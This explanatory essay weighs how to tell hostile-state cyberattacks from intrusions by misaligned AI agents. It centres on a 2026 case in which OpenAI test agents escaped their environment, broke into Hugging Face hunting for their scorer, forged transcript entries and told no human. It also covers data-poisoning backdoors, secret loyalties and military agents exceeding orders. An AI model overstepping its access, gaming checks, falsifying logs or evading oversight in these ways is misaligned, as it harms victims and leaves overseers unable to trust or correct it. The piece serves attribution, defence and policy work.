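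Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and recognised that the software around the model looked like a tool for security research. It did not know which model was involved, but considered that it might be either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In both cases, it assumed that a person wanted the attack. The company reported the intrusion to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the intrusion as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

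OpenAI did not know either that the intruders were its own agents. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

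Investigators could tell that OpenAI's agents were responsible because records from both companies matched in several places, and because OpenAI had transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. The server name alone would not have proved much, since a hacker could have broken into OpenAI and attacked from there.

OpenAI could have found out earlier that agents were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to agents scanning the internal network during a security test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

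### What METR found

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, was working with METR under contract.

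About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages and files, and exchanged more than 70,000 of them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

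The agents organised themselves, with no person assigning their roles. Some coordinated the attack and gave out assignments, while others specialised in one part of it. They also developed shared signals for claiming a job, pausing it or objecting to it. A victim who saw only the result might reasonably suspect a disciplined hacking unit with officers in charge.

The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their answers would be scored. Their test required each agent to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of text as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the targets, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents soon worked out the text by other means, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any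 such check, so they could have passed by handing in the text.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged that the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of the agents and to find solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and none alerted a human.

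The agents also falsified some of their own logs. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such false entry. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, although they could not exclude better-hidden ones. The agents' reasoning suggests they meant to fool the automated scorer, not a human investigator. They often tried to get past automated security checks but seldom considered how to avoid detection by people. In the clearest exceptions, agents labelled a few harmful changes to Hugging Face's files as harmless tests.

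These findings have weaknesses. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published text. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The details of motive and concealment are therefore less certain than the numbers suggest. The basic finding, that nobody had ordered the attack, is more certain because it fits over a thousand transcripts and both companies' records, and because it is embarrassing for OpenAI. The company described its models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

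### The RubyGems packages

RubyGems is a public library from which programmers download ready-made software packages for the language Ruby. On 11 May 2026 the security firm Mend.io flagged more than 120 malicious packages there. Within a day, according to the firm's report, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, thousands of accounts had published tens of thousands of such packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users.

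People close to the response to the RubyGems incident disagreed about what it was. Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io called it a major malicious attack, aimed mostly at his own side, and said some of the packages carried working exploits (The Hacker News, 2026). Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* also treated RubyGems' staff as the target. But Marty Haught, a Ruby Central board member, called it a coordinated spam campaign, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

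At about the same time, the security firm Socket found more than 150 packages that fitted none of these descriptions. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) reports that the packages collected pages from British local councils' websites, packaged them as gems and published them in the library. Hardly anyone downloaded the packages, and Socket thought they were too noisy and repetitive to be an attempt to infect many programmers. It was unclear whether they were connected to the larger flood.

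A spy has no obvious reason to store council web pages in a software library. The websites are public, so a foreign service could simply read them, and a thief could not sell the pages. The behaviour makes more sense if an agent had the task of collecting web pages and treated the library as a convenient place to keep them.

The first public claim linking the episode to OpenAI's agents came in September 2026 and covered more than 2,000 packages. It was based on the packages' names, the files they had in common and how they retrieved material. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), a July entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, shows the kind of clue a name can provide. It lists a gem whose name begins with "oaifetchgem" and ends in what look like random letters. "OAI" is a common abbreviation for OpenAI, but the entry does not mention the company, and anybody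 can put those letters in a name.

These resemblances are weaker evidence than the matching records in the Hugging Face case. The dates also need explaining, because OpenAI's technical report dates its agents' first successful unauthorised use of the internet to around 26 May, two weeks after the flood began. However, at least one of OpenAI's training runs had authorised internet access by 13 May. If the packages came from OpenAI's agents, the agents probably used authorised access of this kind or an earlier breach.

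### Signs that separate the cases

The table compares what the three cases looked like. Its last column combines the flood and the council packages, whose connection was unclear in May.

| Sign | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | People picked about 30 organisations of interest to spies | Agents went looking for material about their own test | A public software library and council websites |
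| Use of the data | Sorted by intelligence value | Searched for clues about scoring and shared among agents | Public pages stored where hardly anyone fetched them |
| Concealment | Operators hid their purpose from Claude | Encrypted commands, but readable logs left behind | Little; the council packages were noisy and repetitive |
| Tempo | Several operations a second at peak | About 17,600 actions in four and a half days | Tens of thousands of packages within about a day |
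| Infrastructure | Commercial AI accounts and common hacking tools | Exposed passwords and other people's services | Thousands of new accounts |

What an intruder does with the data is probably the best evidence a victim has of who is behind the intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, it was more useful than the choice of target, because a company that stores other firms' AI models and private code would also be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. The agents downloaded four private collections of code, as a spy might, but they kept searching for material about one hacking test, which would have been a strange priority for a spy. Hugging Face could see the searches, but the pattern would only have made sense to someone who knew that the test was running. The hospital would have the same difficulty. An intruder that ignored patient records and copied waiting times would seem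 incompetent unless investigators considered that it might be an AI agent gathering figures for a table.

Concealment is harder to interpret. According to the company's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents sent encrypted commands, most of which Hugging Face deciphered. States use encryption too. But the agents also left their own logs on an outside service, where Hugging Face recovered them and used them to reconstruct the attack. This seems less like a state, because a careful intelligence service would hide from investigators as well as from alarms. Hugging Face also believed that some of the activity was a decoy. It may have been, but hundreds of agents repeating one another's experiments would produce a good deal of pointless activity without intending to distract anyone.

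Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. This rules out vandalism, but a spy would also avoid breaking things.

The speed of a campaign is only a rough guide to whether machines or people carried it out. The Hugging Face agents averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds, which a large team working in shifts might manage. GTG-1002, the only one of the three campaigns that people directed, peaked at several operations per second. A peak can't be compared fairly with an average, but the figures show that high automation does not rule out a state. A government can use an agent, as anyone else can, because it works quickly and needs little supervision.

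Technique does not help much either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found the Hugging Face intruder's speed and autonomy new, but not its methods. GTG-1002 relied on ordinary open-source tools, which would not have revealed a government's involvement. Coordination is equally ambiguous now that 700 agents have divided up an attack among themselves. Timing can also mislead. Most of the Hugging Face intrusion happened over a weekend, when human attackers prefer to strike because fewer defenders are at work, but the timing came from OpenAI starting its test the Tuesday before.

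Infrastructure helps investigators most when it leads to an owner, as OpenAI's server name did. The other services the agents used led only to people whose passwords or computers the agents had borrowed.

### Combining the signs

Investigators rarely have one decisive piece of evidence, so they have to combine several weak ones. They can do this with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

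Suppose the hospital's intruder moved quickly, hid itself badly and took only the waiting times, which are useless for spying or making money. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | State | Criminals | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a fast, poorly hidden attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a target without spying or money value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
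| Product of the three | 0.0035 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 |
| Probability after the evidence | 17% | 12% | 71% |

The products add up to 0.0210, so the probability of a misaligned agent is 0.0150 / 0.0210, or about 71%. This explanation has gone from the least likely to the most likely. Neither sign alone would have been enough to make it the most likely. After the first sign, the probability of a misaligned agent would be 33%, and a state operation would still be the most likely explanation at 39%.

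Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the two signs are independent within each explanation. If a state did it, for example, a badly hidden attack must be no more or less likely to have a worthless target than a well-hidden one. This is doubtful, because an inexperienced unit might both hide its attack badly and choose a poor target. The two signs together would then be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

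The starting probabilities also matter. If the investigators had started with 1% for the agent and 74% for the state, the same evidence would have raised the agent's probability to about 33%. A government that has suffered years of attacks from one rival will probably start with a high probability for that rival, and may need a lot of evidence to change its mind.

### False flags

The calculation also assumes that nobody has planted misleading evidence. A *false flag* is an operation made to look like someone else's work, and states used them in cyberspace long before AI agents could carry out intrusions. In 2018 an attack disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malware contained traces of a North Korean group, but the security firm Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of the most telling traces. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence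 officers with the attack. A false trail may also involve another group's real tools. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that a Russian group had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them for its own operations.

A state that wanted to pass for a misaligned agent could attack quickly and carelessly, and choose a worthless target. Suppose the chance of each sign under the state explanation rises to 0.3 and the rest of the invented example stays the same. The product for the state explanation is now 0.70 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, and the total for all explanations is 0.0805. The probability of a state operation goes back up to about 78%, and the probability of a misaligned agent falls to about 19%.

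Even this probably understates the problem, because a state imitating an agent would imitate both signs at once. If the same 30% of state operations showed both, the chance of a state operation showing the pair would be 0.3 rather than 0.09, and the probability that a state was responsible would reach about 92%. Much less imitation would still cause doubt. Under the original figures, one state operation in 200 shows both signs by chance. If the true rate were about one in 47, a state and an agent would be equally likely. Nobody knows the real rate precisely enough to distinguish between these two figures.

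How much a state gives up by imitating a misaligned agent depends on what it wants. An intelligence service that wants the patient records can't easily restrict itself to waiting times, because it wouldn't get the records. It could take both to disguise the theft, but investigators might notice which files it copied. A service that wants to disrupt the hospital gives up much less by looking careless, because an attack that looks careless can still cause the disruption. Investigators should therefore trust the signs of a misaligned agent less after sabotage than after a theft.

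Before the Hugging Face case became public, a state had little to gain from posing as a misaligned agent, because few people would have attributed a strange intrusion to an agent that nobody had sent. A false flag is therefore an unlikely explanation for the RubyGems packages of May 2026. This reasoning is weaker for later cases, because anyone can now read detailed accounts of how OpenAI's agents behaved. A state can also rent the same commercial model, or download an open-weight one, and its operation will then show many of that model's habits without deliberate imitation.

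Misaligned agents can leave misleading evidence themselves. In AISI's exercise, one invented people to vouch for its code. An investigator who assumed that a human intelligence officer was behind every fake identity would have looked for a state operation.

### Logs that survive

Behaviour is relatively easy to imitate, but matching records in two organisations are hard to fake, so the most useful preparation is to keep records that an intruder can't reach. Hugging Face matched the agents' abandoned logs against its own, and OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents had written down their reasoning. A victim normally has only its own records. The hospital could identify every file the intruder opened from its logs and still not know why the intruder opened them.

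Agents can damage the records too. About 7% of the OpenAI transcripts contained false entries, and restarts had erased parts of others. The agents had also gained administrator rights over the system where they left messages. OpenAI replaced that system on 6 July, erasing the earlier messages, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. A developer can reduce these losses by copying every log to a separate computer that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. This would not correct entries that were false when first recorded, although a second log from the network might contradict them.

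Logs are also useful only if someone can read them in time. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days and still had to trust an AI model's summaries. A hospital could not do that, and a government that has to decide on a response within hours could not wait that long. Victims would at least benefit from arranging access in advance to an AI model that does not refuse to analyse attack material. Hugging Face had to find one during the incident.

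### Identifiers for agents

An agent could carry the equivalent of a car's number plate, which lets witnesses report the car without knowing the driver. Its operator would attach an identifier to each request the agent sends to an outside website, naming the company responsible and the run. To prevent forgery, the company would sign the identifier with a secret cryptographic key, and the website would check the signature with a matching public key. The hospital could then look up the company, call it and ask it to stop the run. This might take minutes, whereas OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the intrusion ended.

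The scheme works best for agents that misbehave while using their normal connection. OpenAI's agents escaped that connection and worked partly through other people's computers, where no company software would have added an identifier. The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records was an accidental identifier, so even an escaped agent may leave an identifying trace. But the hospital could learn almost nothing from a missing identifier, since states, criminals and escaped agents would all lack one.

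A valid identifier could also mislead investigators. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's signing key, it could make its own attack look like the work of that company's agent, and investigators might believe it because signatures are hard to forge. Companies would need to replace their keys often and keep a separate record of each run, so they could check whether the run named in the identifier took place. The hospital should treat the identifier as a reason to call the company, not as proof that the company's agent was responsible.

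### A duty to search

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim. A rule could require large developers to check whether they were the source, too. After a serious intrusion with signs of an AI agent, the victim would share details such as the stolen passwords, the addresses involved and the times. Each large developer would have to compare these with its own records within a few days and report the result. The victim could keep the passwords secret by sending scrambled versions that match only if both sides hold the same password. A search on 17 July might also have protected OpenAI, because its agents were still breaking into its internal systems two days later.

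The invented example shows how much a search could add. In the version where a state imitates both signs, the probability that a misaligned agent is responsible is 19%. Suppose that, if an agent is responsible, a search has a 50% chance of finding a run that used the hospital's passwords while working on an unrelated task. If a state or criminals are responsible, suppose that chance is only 0.1%, to allow for planted records. Finding such a run would raise the probability of a misaligned agent to about 99%. Finding none would lower it to about 10%, which is evidence against an agent but doesn't rule one out.

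The developer must also check where the instructions came from. If the activity matches a customer's account, it may be misuse, as with GTG-1002, where Anthropic used its records to trace the activity to people who had chosen the victims. The same duty could therefore help expose states that use commercial models, if the developer reports what it finds.

Developers have reasons not to search hard for a match, since finding one brings lawsuits and bad publicity. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, but it decided which questions they could examine, and they could not run the main model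 because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The law could set these terms in advance and require the company to keep a secure working copy of the model.

Detection can take weeks, as in the Australian portal case, so even an honest search may come too late. Developers cannot search at all when the agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model, because they have no record of what people do with it. Only the agent's operator could have logged its activity, and the operator may be a small company that kept no logs or a foreign service that will not share them.

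## Where do the two risks overlap, and is the distinction worth keeping?

Both a state and a misaligned system could be behind the attack on the hospital, so even complete logs might not single out one of them. A government may order an operation and lose control of the agent carrying it out, or it may secretly alter a company's model that does harm much later. In such cases, investigators need to ask whether anyone intended each step.

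### A cyber agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a military orders an AI agent to disable a rival army's supply network. The agent can't get into the network directly, but it discovers that the army rents computers from a company that also serves a hospital. It shuts down the company's systems, and the hospital goes offline along with the army's depots. The government intended to attack the army, but it didn't intend to attack the shared supplier, which the agent chose without any officer's approval.

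State cyberattacks spread beyond their target countries long before AI agents could run them. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, now known as NotPetya, in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread by itself from network to network, crippled companies far outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping group Maersk, and reached companies in Russia. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017, at more than $14 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether the Russian officers failed to foresee the spread or didn't care.

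NotPetya is a precedent for a state losing control of the damage its software causes, but the software itself could not adapt and did what its programmers had written. Anyone who read the code beforehand could have predicted that it would spread. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its operators can't check them all in advance.

It may also be unclear whether an agent has exceeded its orders, and the broader the orders, the harder it is to tell what the state intended. In an example from Dubber and Lazar, a state tells an agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent learns from stolen documents that the electoral commission prints its rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the commission's servers eight days before the vote. The state wanted something like this, but no person chose the servers or the date. The order would also have covered cutting the power on polling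 day, even if a hospital lost its electricity as a result.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents anyway, because a threat to power, fuel and water supplies gives them leverage over rivals. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar worry most about an agent that copies itself. A runaway tank stops when its fuel runs out, but software can keep running on any computer it can access, and defenders have to find every copy. If an agent has spread to 200 machines and defenders have an independent 98% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

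Sceptics reply that such agents would be too fragile to work without supervision, and that copying large models would create enough traffic to reveal them. The fragility objection has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents kept up an intrusion into Hugging Face for days without human direction. Dubber and Lazar answer the traffic objection by pointing to several past thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without being detected in time. But the Hugging Face case does not show that an agent can survive without its developer's computers, and OpenAI was able to lock the main model away afterwards.

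A state can also lose control of its agent before ordering any attack, if the agent escapes during a test. The victim would then find software that a military had built for sabotage, although nobody had ordered an operation. If a rival government later takes over the military's command channel, the agent's next attack would be deliberate again, but on the rival's orders.

### A model that secretly serves a state

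In other cases the state acts first and the harm comes much later. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write nearly all new software at leading American companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal passwords from engineers at an AI developer and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code libraries with material that passes the filter. The developer's next model trains on this material and learns to add subtle security flaws whenever it recognises American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, when nobody can separate the safe code from the unsafe.

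In this chain, the officers act deliberately when they plant the training material, and after that they don't need to send the model any orders. The model is now misaligned from the developer's point of view but well aligned with the officers. A programmer who caught it adding a flaw couldn't tell from that whether a foreign service had planted the behaviour or the model had learned it from a badly designed reward.

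Some of this is already possible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code libraries that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users get past the model's restrictions. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The number was about the same for models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger, so the result may not carry over to them.

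Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains it, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. In an Anthropic experiment that CNAS describes, models with planted backdoors passed standard safety tests, and the backdoors survived safety training.

Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about a *secret loyalty*, in which a model works for the attacker in many kinds of situations, without a trigger, and hides what it is doing. They think current models can't do this yet but may soon be able to. A secret loyalty would also be harder for a state to plant. Material the state puts in public code libraries may never reach the training run, or may not have the intended effect. Tampering with the later, more selective stages of training gives more control but usually requires someone inside the company.

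A misaligned model could do the same with no state involved. Developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. Banerjee and Aarne therefore list misaligned AI as a threat actor alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorists.

### A stolen model that its thief can't control

A state that steals a model's weights gets the model's skills and flaws without the developer's monitoring, records of past misbehaviour or later corrections. Suppose the state uses the model to spy on a ministry, and the agent breaks into a hospital because it expects to find a minister's password there. The state intended the theft and the spying, but not the break-in. The same would be true if the state had built the agent itself, but it has less chance of preventing the break-in with a stolen model because it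 knows the model less well.

The formula from Bouke's review of incidents, *e* = *a* × *b*, shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. The chance of an unwanted effect, *e*, is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds at each attempt, *a*, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards let it succeed, *b*. If *a* is 5% and the developer's safeguards let 2% of these tries succeed, *e* is 0.1%. If the thief's safeguards let half of them succeed, the same model has an *e* of 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. The thief may also retrain the model to remove its restrictions, which could raise *a*.

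No such case is publicly known, but states have lost control of stolen hacking tools. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had taken from America's National Security Agency. Within weeks the WannaCry worm used one of them to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The comparison is imperfect because a hacking tool does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas a stolen agent could do harm its new owner didn't want.

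Dubber and Lazar warn governments against giving such agents to proxies, such as friendly hacking groups, for similar reasons. Unlike a thief, a proxy has the sponsor's permission, but its safeguards may be no better. Governments use proxies partly so that they can deny involvement, which also gives them a reason not to supervise them closely.

### A race that cuts testing short

Rivalry between states can cause an accident even if neither state attacks the other. For example, a government fears that a rival will field better AI agents and presses its own developers to release theirs sooner. To meet the deadline, one developer drops two months of testing that would have exposed its agent's tendency to break into networks for missing data. The agent then breaks into the hospital, which neither the government nor the developer intended. This is the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

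Official policy reflects the pressure to move quickly. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the US Defense Department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Dubber and Lazar expect states to field cyber agents as soon as they can, even without full testing.

Each state can have good reason to cut testing even though both end up worse off if both do it. Suppose that cutting testing raises the chance of a serious accident by 15 percentage points, and that an accident does 20 units of harm to each state. A state that cuts testing then loses 3 units on average, and so does its rival. If cutting also gains it 4 units, by putting it ahead or keeping it from falling behind, it ends up 1 unit better off whatever the rival does. But if both states cut testing, neither gets ahead, and each loses 6 units on average.

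The first country to get advanced AI may not stay ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should care about AI's benefits minus the costs of its accidents. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader.

This result depends heavily on how much damage accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units a year and the leader loses 90 of them to accidents, keeping 10. A rival that starts three years later but loses 5% less to accidents keeps 14.5 a year, and its total gains overtake the leader's nearly ten years after the leader started. If the leader loses only 20 units a year, a rival with the same 5% advantage takes 243 years to catch up. A government that expects few accidents would therefore need another reason to slow down.

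### The case for keeping the distinction

CNAS gives two reasons for treating misalignment separately from tampering by an adversary. Misalignment can arise in training with no adversary involved, so a laboratory that kept out every spy could still produce a misaligned system. It may also get worse as systems become more capable, because the same skill that helps a system stop missing the right targets would help one that has learned to aim at the wrong targets hit them more often.

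The second reason separates the two risks less clearly. A secretly altered model also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because it can serve the attacker more skilfully and hide this better. Misalignment also doesn't always increase with capability. CNAS itself notes that some OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved less than their less capable predecessors. The better argument is that a model can be misaligned without an adversary, so no amount of security against states can remove the risk.

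Some remedies for misalignment also have no equivalent against a state. Models that learn during training to exploit loopholes in their rewards sometimes go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. CNAS describes research in which telling a model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour. A foreign intelligence service would not be expected to behave better if it were given permission to break in. Punishing a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to stop writing them down, which leaves the developer with less warning.

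Defenders of the distinction add that some policies reduce one risk but increase the other. Releasing a military agent early, for example, may help against a hostile state but leaves less time to find misalignment. Secrecy can involve the same tradeoff, since a laboratory that locks its best model away from spies also makes the model harder for outside researchers to test.

Ngo (2024), who wants to drop the distinction, gives a well-known example of conflicting policies in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He considers whether developers should release models openly. If the danger is terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons, open release looks bad because it gives them the model. If the danger is a state's weapons programme, open release may be good, because the state will have capable AI anyway and everyone else could use the open model for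 defence.

The example shows that the right policy can depend on who the threat is. But terrorists and states would both be misusing AI, so it doesn't show that policy depends on the difference between misuse and misalignment. Here, the right policy depends on whether the attacker could get a capable model without the release.

Open release also has mixed effects on the risk from misalignment. If an openly released model turns out to be misaligned, its developer can't recall or correct the copies, and careless operators may run them with few safeguards. But outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and defenders can use it when commercial models refuse to help, as Hugging Face's analysts did. Speed and secrecy are therefore better examples of policies that reduce one risk while increasing the other.

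### The case against relying on it

Ngo thinks the difference between misuse and misalignment is fading as AI systems become agents. A person who misuses an agent will mostly give it a goal and let it work, and from then on the agent may behave much like a misaligned one. He proposes a single category, the *misaligned coalition*, which is a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. He argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

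The technical work supports him to some extent. A developer needs many of the same tools to watch for misaligned agents as to watch for malicious users. Checking whether some situation makes a well-behaved model act differently is much like checking for a backdoor. CNAS, which keeps the distinction, agrees that many detection and mitigation tools serve both purposes.

Even after a tool finds the bad behaviour, the right repair depends on what caused it. If a state planted the behaviour, the developer can remove the poisoned data, shut the intruders out and return to a version of the model from before the tampering. If the developer's own training reward produced it, an earlier version may have the same flaw, and retraining the same way may bring it back. A developer that wrongly blames spies could spend months securing its offices and then train another misaligned model.

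Ngo's category also leaves out the agent that entered the hospital's systems to fill in a table of waiting times, because neither the agent nor the company running it was trying to seize power. He could reply that he is concerned with larger dangers, and that a government facing a group of people and machines bent on taking power can't delay its response until it knows whether the people or the machines are in charge. That seems right for such a group, but most incidents so far look more like the hospital case.

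Another argument for relying less on the distinction is Jackson's point that most resilience measures don't require anyone to identify the source of an incident. A hospital can keep paper copies of essential records, practise working without its network, and limit how many records any account can change in an hour. A data centre can prepare to switch off one customer's system without shutting down everyone else's. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal feature of life, because agents will act quickly inside systems so tightly connected that nobody can foresee every way failures will combine.

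The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet, and consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that the main defences against both misuse and misalignment lie outside the model, for example in better cybersecurity. A reader who takes misalignment more seriously can accept much of this advice, since more secure hospital networks would help against both risks.

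But the cause affects how well even these measures work. A state attacker can stay under an hourly limit on changes for months, and it can also seek out and destroy the hospital's backups. An agent whose only goal involves waiting times has no reason to attack the backups. A hospital that has planned only for accidents may therefore be unprepared for sabotage.

Resilience also doesn't settle how a government should respond, and Jackson doesn't claim it does. He presents resilience as a supplement to prevention, and he calls rapid investigation "critical" when an incident affects infrastructure, so that operators can fix the fault and regain public trust. His argument is best read as a reason to act before the cause is known, while still looking for it.

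### What ordinary safety standards add

Both threat models can distract from systems that don't work well enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race with China and of AI destroying humanity has weakened established safety standards in defence. Race talk makes slow testing look like it helps the enemy. Talk of extreme risks, in their view, moves attention from whether a particular system is safe for a particular job to vague questions about what AI might one day do.

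Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power, for which engineers worked out explicit limits during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should calculate the risks, but society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now make both judgements. They want elected bodies, courts and civil society to set the limits, and armed forces to keep their existing standards for testing equipment.

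One of their examples involves neither a misaligned system nor a hostile state. According to press reports they cite, Israeli forces in Gaza estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting mobile phones in the area. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. A government that worried only about enemy hackers and runaway AI might never check for such a mistake.

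Established standards are also far stricter than anything AI agents have met. At the highest grade that Khlaaf and Myers West list, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. In Ying and colleagues' simulations, agents broke rules they could see in 9.33% of the runs that gave them the opportunity. If a written rule counted as a safety function, that rate would barely qualify for the lowest grade, which allows failure up to 10% of the time.

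Standards of this kind work best for failures that happen by chance, and this weakness supports keeping the distinction. If a hospital's lock fails once in 10,000 random tries, a state that discovers which try works can open it every time. A misaligned agent that searches for loopholes may find it too. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in all 30,000 trials than it does afterwards. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor.

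Khlaaf and Myers West make a strong case that armed forces and hospitals choosing their own equipment shouldn't use a system unless someone can show it is safe enough for the job. But this rule wouldn't protect a hospital from an agent that somebody else deployed. They also described autonomous AI harm as speculative in April 2025, before agents broke into real companies during tests. A standard for hospital networks would now have to cover such break-ins, though they are not evidence of a threat to humanity's survival.

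A person can distinguish misaligned systems from hostile states without accepting the argument for racing. People who worry about misalignment often want more testing, which conflicts with the faster deployment that people worried about a rival state often want. Someone who treats both risks as one general "AI threat" may not notice this conflict.

### Recording intent at each step

The distinction is worth keeping as a set of questions about each incident. An incident report could record separately whether a state ordered an operation, whether anyone intended the harm, and who can stop the agent. In mixed cases, these are the answers investigators most need, and a report that allowed only "state attack" or "AI accident" would omit them.

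| Case | Did a state order an operation? | Did anyone intend this harm? | Who can stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's obedient agent attacks the hospital | Yes | Yes | The state |
| A company's agent breaks in for waiting times | No | No | The company |
| A state's agent exceeds its orders | Yes | No | The state, if the agent still obeys a stop command |
| A state has secretly altered a company's model | Yes, during training | Yes, at least in general terms | The company that runs the model |
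| A thief can't control a stolen model | Yes, if the thief is a state | No | The thief, but not the developer |
| A developer cut testing because of a race | No | No | The company |

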